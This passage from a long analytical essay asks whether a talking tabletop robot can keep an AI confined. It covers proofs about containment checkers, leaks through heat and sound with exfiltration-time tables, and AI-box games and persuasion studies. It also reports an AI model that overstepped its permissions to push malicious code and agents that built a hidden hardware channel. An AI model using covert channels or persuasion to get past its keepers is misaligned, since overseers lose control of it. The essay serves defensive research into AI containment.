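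The two sides disagree about whether a very capable AI amounts to an arbitrary program. Alfonseca and colleagues think it must, because a machine for tackling epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, whose error rate can be very small but not zero. They also note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a catastrophe.

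Unlike the machines in the proof, the example robot has limited memory. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle follow it until it does. This is little practical help, because a computer with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and for the 128 gigabytes of a Thor computer that number has about 300 billion digits. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs an always-correct checker needs a number of steps on this scale.

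A time limit also makes the problem solvable. If a program may run for only an hour, the keepers can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be right about every program and always be much faster than the sandbox run, because some program will run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write one. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe ones among the shortest programs but 30% among the longest, while watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. These results are reassuring for ordinary software, but they are weaker evidence about a capable AI, which could write a program specifically to defeat the checker.

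Pérez-Acle also points out that watching a program will eventually catch any forbidden action it performs, but no procedure can identify every program that will never perform one. Secrecy is harder to check. One secrecy rule is that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. No procedure can identify every program that keeps this rule, or even every program that breaks it, because an output that has ended looks the same as one that is slow. The rule is close to the mathematical definition of containment in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, but it covers only what a program publishes and ignores timing, so a program could obey it while its hardware leaked the secret as heat or noise.

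Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from related theorems, that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. A second AI supervising the first would need supervision for the same reason. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at one moment. The example robot can be such a system if its keepers prevent it from changing its own weights, though each update they install would need a new check.

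*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests avoiding the problem by building an AI from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always stops. This works for systems that engineers assemble piece by piece, but a language model's weights come from training, so the robot's model has no such proof.

The same approach is more practical when applied to what the AI is allowed to do. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it does not have to judge every program. Some operating systems already admit extension programs only when a checker can prove them safe, so they reject some harmless ones.

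The proof does not rule out total isolation, since step 3 assumes that a computation cut off from the world harms nobody. A box that lets nothing out needs no checker, and it fails Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment only because it also blocks harmless actions. This is the familiar complaint that a perfectly sealed AI is useless.

### What follows for the example robot

Theory partly supports giving the AI a weak body. The proof applies only if the program can perform a harmful operation, and a weak body rules out some of these, such as forcing a door. But the robot can still speak, and whether a sentence does harm depends on the listener, so inspecting the robot can't show whether its speech will be harmful.

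The robot's keepers can also make stealing its weights through heat or noise impractically slow without finding every channel, as long as each channel they miss is slow too. This doesn't rule out a short message, which even a slow channel could carry.

These results mean that a claim of zero leakage requires either complete isolation or a complete list of channels, and nobody has a general method for producing such a list. They don't prove that the robot leaks or that its designers' list is incomplete.

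## Measurements of what heat and sound can carry out

A running computer always gives off heat. A chip works by switching tiny circuits on and off, and each switch uses a little electrical energy. A lift motor puts much of its energy into raising the lift, but a chip raises nothing, so practically all of its energy ends up as heat. Guri (2015), in *BitWhisper*, gives the usual approximation for the power a processor uses:

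P ≈ α C f V²

- P is the power in watts.
- α is the share of the chip that is active.
- C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuits take up when they switch.
- f is the clock frequency, the number of working cycles per second.
- V is the voltage.

A busy chip has a higher α than an idle one, and modern chips also raise f and V under heavier load. A chip therefore draws more power, and gives off more heat, when it does more work. If α doubles and nothing else changes, the heat doubles.

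The robot has to release its heat, so wrapping it in insulation would make the chip overheat until it slowed down or shut off. The Thor computer draws up to 130 watts, so the example robot at full power would give off slightly more heat than a person sitting still. A small body has little surface to lose heat through, so it will usually need a fan, which makes noise. The proposal also requires a loudspeaker and a microphone.

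Keepers could hide changes in the heat by running the chip at full power all the time. This would be a form of Lampson's masking, but it would empty a TurtleBot-sized battery in 12 minutes.

In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, cited heat as one reason that keeping AI models on air-gapped computers would not be enough to stop them communicating. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, agreed that this is physically possible but thought people should deal with more realistic dangers first. Both can be right, depending on how much information heat can carry and how far.

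### Heat between two desktop computers

Guri tested ordinary desktop computers side by side in two offices. Heat carried 1 to 8 bits an hour from one computer to the other at up to 40 centimetres. Beyond that distance, the second computer could not detect the first one's heat.

The range is short because one computer barely warms another. When the two stood next to each other, the second took three minutes to warm by one degree Celsius and 26 minutes to warm by four. At 30 to 35 centimetres, it never warmed by more than one degree. Warming was also slow on a table in the middle of a room, because the warm air could drift away. The first degree took about 25 minutes there, longer than it took for computers 35 centimetres apart beside a wall.

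These conditions are realistic for the setting Guri had in mind. Someone who works with an air-gapped computer often has a second, connected computer at the same desk, and Guri usually found such pairs within 40 centimetres of each other. The conditions are less realistic for the example robot, which sits on an open table and can roll away from whatever is next to it. Its keepers can also move the table.

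Heat doesn't seem to leak much information by accident either. The air temperature inside one of the desktops didn't change during half an hour of writing, browsing and watching videos. A large language model works a chip much harder than a word processor does, so the robot would probably warm up noticeably when it was busy. Someone who measured this could tell that the robot was thinking but would learn very little about what it was thinking.

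The channel worked in both directions, so in principle heat could also carry a short command into an isolated machine. This adds little for the robot, because anyone near enough to warm it could talk to it.

### Sound between laptops

Sound can carry data faster and further than heat. In *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, Hanspach and Goetz (2014) sent about 20 bits a second between two business laptops, using only their built-in speakers and microphones. The laptops faced each other in a corridor about 25 metres long.

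The laptops reached their greatest distance, the often-quoted 19.7 metres, using sound just below the ultrasonic range, which begins at about 20,000 hertz and is too high for people to hear. With fully ultrasonic sound, they reached 8.2 metres. Hanspach and Goetz acknowledged that the lower frequencies might be less stealthy. They also expected that much higher data rates could be achieved over short distances.

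The laptops needed a clear line of sight. Attempts to bounce the sound off walls and doors failed, and people walking between the machines interrupted the signal, though talking nearby made little difference. Other machines could extend the range by passing messages on. In a test in an office and laboratory area, using five laptops with links of 2.8 to 6.2 metres, a message took 18 seconds to make three hops.

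Purpose-built equipment can send data by sound much faster than a laptop's speakers can. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a review from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment in which special ultrasonic devices sent 180,000 bits a second over 6 metres. Such a device would become a problem only if the robot's keepers let somebody fit one to it or overlooked one.

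Radio can carry data faster still. *TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reports a peak of 8.1 million bits a second and a maximum range of 208 metres. According to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026), they measured the two separately, so nobody has shown that speed at that distance. The same article puts most channels across air gaps at bits or kilobits a second. The experiment also relied on a video cable connected to a monitor, neither of which a talking robot needs.

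*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (2023) finds that short range and low speed limit many such attacks in real situations, and that the attacks depend on which parts and accessories the isolated computer has. This dependence is a modest argument for a simple body, because a robot with no screen, indicator lights or spare sockets has fewer parts that could carry information out.

### How long a leak would take

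At one byte each, the example robot's weights come to 560 billion bits. A note of 1,000 characters, about as long as a short email, takes 8,000 bits as plain text. The time to send each is its size divided by the rate.

| Channel | Rate | Time for the weights | Time for the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between desktops, fastest result (Guri) | 8 bits an hour | 8 million years | 6 weeks |
| Sound between laptops (Hanspach and Goetz) | 20 bits a second | 890 years | 7 minutes |
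| Leakage that MIRI would tolerate | 5,000 bits a second | 3.5 years | 2 seconds |
| Special ultrasonic devices, 6 metres apart (MIRI) | 180,000 bits a second | 36 days | 0.04 seconds |
| Radio, peak rate (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.1 million bits a second | 19 hours | 0.001 seconds |

All of these times assume that the channel runs continuously at its full rate, so real transfers would take longer. In the laptop experiment, for example, each transmission lasted about six seconds and held at most 11 characters of text, because addresses and error checks took up the rest. At that rate, the note would take about nine minutes instead of seven.

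The heat and sound channels demonstrated on ordinary computers are too slow to carry out the robot's weights, so a tabletop robot's heat doesn't need to be shielded to protect them. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the transmission times, to 4 million years by heat and about 440 years by sound. Reading the weights aloud at the speed of ordinary speech would take the robot 130 to 180 years.

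A short message, such as a 20-character password, would take 20 hours to send by heat and eight seconds by sound. If the robot ran at full power for 12 minutes on its battery and then stopped, heat could carry fewer than two bits, while sound at 20 bits a second could carry up to 1,800 characters.

Heat is therefore a weak basis for Brown's objection. Sound supports it better, and the robot has to have a loudspeaker.

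### Who set up the two ends

Both experiments measured what a channel can carry once someone has built it. People wrote the software, installed it on both computers, and put the machines where they could detect each other. Guri's scenario begins with an attacker who has already compromised both computers, and Guri considers the isolated one much harder to compromise. Hanspach and Goetz say they did not address how the software would get onto a machine.

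An attacker who only listens, using a side channel, has a harder job because they have to make do with whatever the machine happens to emit. An attacker using a covert channel controls both ends and can choose the signal that is easiest to read. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *SoK*, a survey of research on sound published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025.

Side channels have long been used in practice. In the 1950s British intelligence recovered the secret key of a cipher machine in an Egyptian embassy by listening to the machine. More recently, as Wang and colleagues recount, researchers have recovered up to 94% of keystrokes from recordings of a keyboard, although another experiment recovered only 56% with touch typists. In 2014 a team including the cryptographer Adi Shamir recovered encryption keys from the sounds a computer made while using them.

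The leaks from those machines were all unintended. An eavesdropper could likewise learn something from the robot's sounds without the AI's cooperation, which matters if the robot holds encryption keys or other secrets. The worry about a confined AI, though, is that it will deliberately send a message, which requires someone or something to receive it.

The need for a receiver is a serious obstacle for the AI. A phone on the same table has a microphone, but it won't detect a hidden signal unless it is running software that looks for one. If the AI persuades a person to install that software, it has already used speech to get someone to act for it, and the hidden channel is only a convenience. An accomplice, such as a thief who wants the robot's secrets or another AI system that expects a signal, could also set up a receiver without being asked. Keepers can reduce this danger by controlling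 who and what comes near the robot.

Neither experiment involved an AI, so neither shows that one would discover such a channel by itself. There is some recent evidence that AI systems can discover other kinds of hidden channel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents isolated from one another built a link through computer hardware they shared. Unlike those agents, the robot does not share a processor with a partner at the other end of the link. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a capable AI failing to think of heat or sound.

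### Tolerating a slow leak

MIRI's review estimates the cost of stopping a much better-equipped opponent, and the result is encouraging. It considers a future international agreement on AI in which one party owns a data centre full of AI chips, and the other installs monitors on the data cables to check that the chips do only what the agreement allows. The monitors are useless if the owner can send data around them, so the review aims to cover every physical way of doing that. In this scenario, the owner may be a government and may have hidden transmitters inside the servers.

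The review would accept leakage of a few thousand bits a second because the forbidden activities need far more. One common way of training a model across several groups of machines is useless at that speed, and secretly running a large model across them is nearly useless.

It then lists what a signal could travel through, including air, solid materials, power cables and cooling water. The author argues that such a list can be complete, calls this a strong claim and invites others to find gaps. This answers Lampson's doubts better than a longer list of tricks would, because although there may be no end to the ways a program can encode a message, anything that leaves a box has to pass through its walls, its openings or whatever is connected to it. The review sets heat aside because it is too slow to exceed the limit.

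For each route, the defences are to weaken any signal, add noise that the owner can't predict, listen for signals that shouldn't be there, and inspect the hardware. By Shannon's formula, a radio band a billion hertz wide can carry only 1,000 bits a second if the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some enclosures built to a US security standard weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold over the frequencies tested. An enclosure around AI servers would weaken them less because it needs large openings for air and cables, so the review adds the other defences. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that such shielding existed but that few people outside the military used it. The review names several companies that now sell filters of this kind for power cables.

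The review estimates that the parts for a group of eight server racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million a rack, this is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware.

The figure is tentative. It comes from three weeks of research, nobody has built a prototype, and the review describes the estimate as work in progress. At sites that train models, the strictest protection for data cables could cost several percent by itself. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Each inspection that takes apart a sample of ten racks would tie up or destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

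Inspecting a sample doesn't reliably find rare tampering either. If inspectors open n devices at random, a share p of all devices has been altered, and they never miss an alteration in a device they open, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten racks opened and 10% altered, the chance is 65%. With 1% altered, it falls to about 10%.

### From a guarded data centre to a table

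Some of this is easier with a robot. The keepers build or buy the body themselves, so no owner is hiding transmitters from them, although they do have to trust their suppliers. They can examine the whole machine instead of a sample. If they buy two of the same model, they can take one apart and compare X-rays of the other with it.

A small enclosure is also cheap. The review puts the raw steel for its data-centre enclosure at no more than $445 for 68 square metres, so the steel for a box the size of the robot would cost a few dollars. The filters on the power cables are probably the most expensive item. They are needed because a power line can carry a signal out of the room, and the review cites an experiment that sent 1,000 bits a second this way with software alone. A robot running on its battery has no such cable, but plugging it into the wall, the obvious way around the battery problem,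 would add one.

Sound is harder to deal with. According to the review, ultrasonic devices have no legitimate place in a server, so finding one is evidence of cheating. But a talking robot needs a loudspeaker to speak, so finding one there is not. Metal walls that block ultrasound well would also muffle the robot's voice, so its keepers can't simply enclose it in metal.

The keepers can limit the loudspeaker to the frequencies that speech needs. Hanspach and Goetz tested a software filter that removed sound above 18,000 hertz, and it stopped the inaudible communication completely. On the robot, the filter should be a separate piece of hardware between the computer and the loudspeaker, because an AI that could change its computer's software might be able to switch off a software filter. With the filter in place, the robot could still hide a message in sounds people can hear, but the keepers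 can record and study those sounds.

The percentages don't apply to a tabletop robot. If the robot costs $10,000, 1% of its price is $100, which wouldn't pay a guard for a day. MIRI expects its defences to work in a facility with fences, cameras and staff who control every visitor. The example robot is meant to be near people, who usually carry phones, and a family couldn't keep it in a guarded room as a laboratory could.

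The assumption about the opponent is the most doubtful. The owner in MIRI's scenario wants to keep the benefits of the agreement and loses them if caught once, so a good chance of detection may deter cheating. A confined AI also has something to lose, since keepers who catch it signalling can switch it off, but it might expect them to replace it soon anyway, or care about something that a single message would achieve. The keepers confined it because they were unsure of its goals, so they can't count on those goals to make it cautious.

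An owner who wants to train a forbidden model needs a hidden channel for weeks or months, which gives the sensors a new chance to detect it every day, but a confined AI could send the 1,000-character note in two seconds at the rate MIRI would tolerate. Keepers who detect the note afterwards can punish the AI or shut it down, but they can't take the message back.

### A few thousand bits or one

At 5,000 bits a second, a channel carries 54 million bytes a day, or about nine million words of plain text. In 1985, the US Department of Defense would not call a computer system secure if it had a hidden channel faster than 100 bits a second, a fiftieth of that rate. Schroeder de Witt argues that a strategic sender may need only a single bit to do serious harm.

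The two positions are compatible because they concern different harms. A rate limit protects against secretly training or copying a model, but no limit that MIRI considers would stop a single bit from getting through. At the fastest rate measured for heat, 8 bits an hour, one bit gets through every seven and a half minutes.

For the example robot, then, MIRI's approach works well for protecting the weights but poorly for preventing messages. To prevent messages, the keepers would do better to remove possible receivers than to pay for more shielding. They could keep other electronics well over 40 centimetres from the robot, ban phones and computers from the room, and close the door, since the laptops needed a line of sight. These precautions cost almost nothing and would have stopped both the heat and the sound experiments, though more sensitive equipment might detect signals from further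 away. The keepers can't remove the person asking the questions, because that person has to hear the robot.

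## Experiments on whether talk alone is safe

Much therefore depends on how well the person questioning the example robot resists what it says. People have tested this by playing the part of a confined AI in a game, and researchers have measured how much real AI systems change what people think and do.

### The AI-box game

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now MIRI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a capable AI in sealed hardware. They said nothing the AI told them could make them release it, since they could always say no. He offered to play the AI while one of them played the gatekeeper. The two would type to each other in private for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end.

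He won in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and in July against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. He then wrote down rules for future games:

- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so a trick doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.
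- There is one gatekeeper, who alone decides and may not consult friends.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He accepted three of these offers, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. His overall record was three wins in five games.

Several people have repeated the game. According to LessWrong's page on AI boxing, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of the games. In 2013, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and proposed stricter rules requiring the gatekeeper to read and consider every message. Tuxedage ended that year with three wins and three losses. More recently, *I played the AI box game as the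 Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch, who had been certain of winning, gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

### How much the games prove

In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky said the game was meant to show that people were wrong to think nothing could convince them. One honest win is enough to show that. If a person can persuade a determined gatekeeper in an evening, the gatekeeper's inability to imagine losing is poor evidence that a more capable AI would fail to persuade them.

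It is harder to tell whether the wins were of that kind, because the players have kept the conversations secret. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy in another message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), arguing that people who read a transcript would decide it wouldn't have convinced them and learn nothing. This is a fair point about readers, but the secrecy also hides whether the gatekeeper tried to win. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper who wanted people to worry about AI could simply have agreed to lose. Someone outside Tuxedage's winning game did read its log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but no one can tell from a log how much the gatekeeper wanted to win.

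Even the stakes are uncertain. On Yudkowsky's 2002 page, the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. But the gatekeeper staked $20 against nothing and paid up, according to a footnote in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. The discrepancy may be a slip of memory, but without transcripts, most of the evidence is what the participants remember.

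The players were also unusual. Yudkowsky preferred gatekeepers who were already arguing for an AI box, and nearly everyone involved belonged to a small online community that takes talk of superintelligence seriously. Money seems to have mattered too. The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game later wrote that they had meant to be indifferent to the money because they were curious about Yudkowsky's methods, and thought he couldn't beat anyone with a real reason to win. Under Datawitch's post, one commenter offered to play gatekeeper and bet up to $100,000 against $10,000. Others there said they had won as gatekeeper, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported because they seem too dull to write up. Tuxedage, who had good reason to make the game look winnable for the AI, said AI wins were the exception.

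A person playing the AI is presumably less persuasive than a capable AI would be, so the games may understate the danger. But the gatekeeper also knows that typing "you are out" releases nothing. With a real AI, the gatekeeper would have stronger reasons both to refuse, since release could be catastrophic, and to agree, since it could seem to promise enormous benefits.

The rules also remove precautions that any sensible keeper would take. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that a week has passed and carry on. A real delay could matter because the effect of the AI's persuasion may wear off. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage was unsure about the decision at first and, after more thought, no longer stood by it. The result might have been different if nobody had been allowed to act on a request until several days after the conversation.

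One of Datawitch's commenters compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and very rarely talk their way out. A hospital worker replied with some recent escapes, but none involved persuading a guard. The comparison is some evidence that gatekeepers can resist persuasion, but inmates are not usually much cleverer than their guards, and guards don't go to them for expert advice.

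The games can't give a usable failure rate either. Suppose the chance that a gatekeeper gives in is one in a thousand per conversation, and the robot has ten conversations a day for a year. If each conversation carries the same independent chance, the probability of at least one release is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

A researcher would need about 3,000 games without a release to show with 95% confidence that the chance of release per conversation is below one in a thousand. The games by Yudkowsky, Corwin, Tuxedage and Datawitch total fewer than 50, and many ended in release.

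### AI systems against expert persuaders

Experiments with real AI systems are far larger and much better documented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

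| Persuader | Preparation | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
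| AI held to human length and speed | Not applicable | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | Not applicable | About 13 |

The best human persuader in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. No individual persuader did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

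The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though participants were deciding about very little money.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's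 claims were false.

Speaking aloud wouldn't slow the robot to the debaters' pace. An unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which the robot could speak in 11 to 16 minutes. People might take in less by listening than by reading, but the experiments tested only text.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable.

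### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These participants were paid to have a conversation on a topic they hadn't chosen themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, let voters from three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight:

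- The covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open-argument group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

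The covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect. A finer measure, an average of three questions on a five-point scale, did detect a shift from the covert argument, but of only 0.05 points, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation.

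Part of the reason was that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make this more likely. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument moved the people it did reach by only 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in an open one. The covert chatbot still left people slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

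In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar view by looking outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that is more persuasive than any human expert, the effects should be visible, but finds no evidence of them.

This is reassuring about elections but less so about gatekeepers. A voter can go weeks without discussing politics, but a gatekeeper's job is to talk to the AI every working day, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. Keepers can forbid any discussion of release, but an AI could still slant its answers on the subject they are asking about.

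### From changed opinions to an opened box

Neither experiment tested whether people would release a confined AI. Participants changed a rating or gave away part of a small bonus. They had not been told to resist, and nobody would have blamed them for being persuaded. A gatekeeper would know that the speaker was an AI with a possible motive, would have orders to refuse, and might lose a job or worse by giving in. We can therefore infer little about whether a gatekeeper would disobey those orders from a 13-point shift on a question about British policy.

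The results are also averages, but an AI may need to persuade only one gatekeeper once to get out. An AI that barely affects most gatekeepers but wins over one in a thousand would look harmless in either experiment. The effects fade over months, but this offers little protection because a release takes minutes.

In both experiments people instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that an AI would try to on its own. A test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in the summer of 2026 is better evidence of that. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model working on a security exercise went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was asking for something that would help with the exercise, not for its release.

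### Alice's hands

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts its blueprint for an advanced machine and means to build it, because the gatekeeper hasn't agreed to let the AI out. But building the machine would let the AI affect the world without leaving the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their main argument against confinement on this, and it needs no manipulation. It runs as follows:

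1. People build a superhuman AI because they want something they can't produce themselves, such as a new technology.
2. To be safe, they let it talk to only one person, Alice.
3. To get the technology, Alice has to carry out steps that she doesn't fully understand.
4. The AI's choices now shape the world through what she does. It has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'"
5. Her keepers could prevent this by ignoring everything the AI says, or by burying it in concrete. The AI would then be safe but useless.

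The argument holds even if Alice is incorruptible and refuses every request for release. It depends only on her following advice she can't check, which is what the keepers wanted her to do. The AI's small, feeble body makes no difference, because Alice uses her own strength to carry out the advice.

The argument is sound for an AI far beyond human understanding whose advice people follow blindly, but it is weaker if the AI is less capable or people check its advice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that using the AI loses the safety, which overlooks the options between leaving the robot in concrete and obeying it blindly. A doctor who asks the robot which of three standard drugs suits a patient can look each of them up, and the worst the robot can do is recommend the least suitable. If the robot proposes a new compound, the doctor can't predict what it will do. Both answers are useful, but the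 second gives the robot much more control over what happens. How much usefulness must be given up for safety therefore depends on how much of the advice somebody other than the AI can verify.

### Shorter answers

Armstrong's suggestion of allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would prevent the long, claim-filled replies that were so persuasive in the experiments. Milder limits are less effective, since an AI held to about 55 words a message still moved people by about 10 points, as much as the best-prepared humans did. These studies did not test one-word answers, but such answers would probably leave the AI little room to argue.

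An AI that can give only one-word answers can still steer its user's choices. Suppose a laboratory has a million candidate drugs and asks the AI yes-or-no questions to narrow them down. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 answers are enough for the AI to choose one drug, just as if it had named it. Alice is in the same position, except that she has no explanation to examine. If she stops after five answers, the AI has had less influence, but she still has more than 30,000 candidates to test.

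Confining the AI this way also makes it much less useful. It can help only after someone thinks of the right question, so it can judge people's ideas but can't offer new ones.

### Several gatekeepers

Requiring several people to agree before anyone releases the AI or acts on its advice costs less. Yudkowsky listed committee versions of the game in 2002 but had no time to play them. If each of three gatekeepers has a 10% chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance is

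1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Adding people therefore helps only if the lock really requires all of them. Otherwise each new gatekeeper is another person to persuade.

It is doubtful that the keepers would judge independently of one another. Three colleagues who hear the same argument, share a training course and trust each other's judgement may well give in together. Choosing keepers with different backgrounds can reduce this risk, as can having some of them read a record of the conversation later, without talking to the AI. Velez and colleagues argue that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the AI says, so outsiders can compare its answers and look for a slant.

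A committee of three uses three people's time to do one person's work, and it can't answer an urgent question until its slowest member is ready. It also doesn't help with the Alice problem if no member can check the advice, because the members can unanimously approve a plan that none of them understands.

### Answers that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding two smaller factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are similar. If keepers ask the AI only such questions, they can check its answers themselves, so it doesn't matter how persuasive it is. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since Alice no longer acts on trust.

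However, the check covers only what the keepers thought to specify. A program can pass every test and also do something that no test looked for, which is why a maintainer reads new code before accepting it. The restriction also rules out most of what people would ask a capable AI. No quick procedure can confirm a treatment plan or an economic policy, and a trial of a new drug can take years. Keepers could still benefit from the AI's superb work in mathematics and programming, but they would have to leave the rest of its abilities unused.

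A weaker version lets the AI discuss anything but has people check its factual claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI systems permitted to lie could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, and that instructing them to give only accurate information greatly reduced this effect. A confined AI might ignore such an instruction, so people would have to check its claims themselves. At 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, checking would take much longer than the conversation. The AI could also persuade people with accurate claims, and pass every check, by choosing carefully which truths to mention.

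Training an AI not to argue for dangerous things has the same weakness, and so far it works inconsistently. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control. Their predecessors refused almost none. Newer models may refuse more, but confinement is supposed to work even when training has failed.

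### An AI that knows little about people

Chalmers worried that a confined AI could use its knowledge of psychology against its observers. Removing that knowledge would mean training a model without most human writing, since novels, letters and arguments all show how people think. Such a model might do algebra or design circuits, but it couldn't advise a patient and might not understand a spoken question, so it would not be the talking robot in the example.

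Withholding facts about the particular gatekeepers is much easier. Tuxedage advises against playing the game with friends, partly because friends can tailor their arguments, and the gatekeeper Datawitch lost to a housemate who knew them well. The larger experiments give less support to the idea that persuasion depends on personal knowledge. The AI that beat the debaters was talking to strangers and relied on facts about the issue. Velez and colleagues let people bring personal notes from their previous AI system, yet the covert arguments still had very little effect.

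The precaution is still worth taking because it has few drawbacks. Keepers can leave the gatekeepers' names and histories out of the robot's files, change the gatekeepers often, and wipe the robot's memory between conversations. Only the wiping makes the robot much less useful, since it can't work on a problem that takes more than one conversation if it forgets each one. Its keepers could give it written notes on the work, but they would have to read the notes first and, if the robot had written them, check them like the rest of its advice.

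## Escape routes that designers did not foresee

Banning phones from the room, filtering the loudspeaker and changing the gatekeepers all close routes that somebody has thought of. Critics of confinement worry more about the routes that nobody has thought of. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designers block the routes they know about.
2. A complicated system may have others.
3. A searcher with more skill, time or patience than the designers may find one.
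4. The designers' failure to think of an open route is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Even a very clever AI can find only escape routes that exist. A child who has learned the right moves can hold a superintelligence to a draw at noughts and crosses, because the game is small enough for people to have checked every position. Chess is too big for that, so a stronger player may see a way to beat a grandmaster that the grandmaster missed. The argument that an AI will find routes its designers did not foresee is strongest against boxes with many interacting parts, and weakest against boxes simple enough to check completely.

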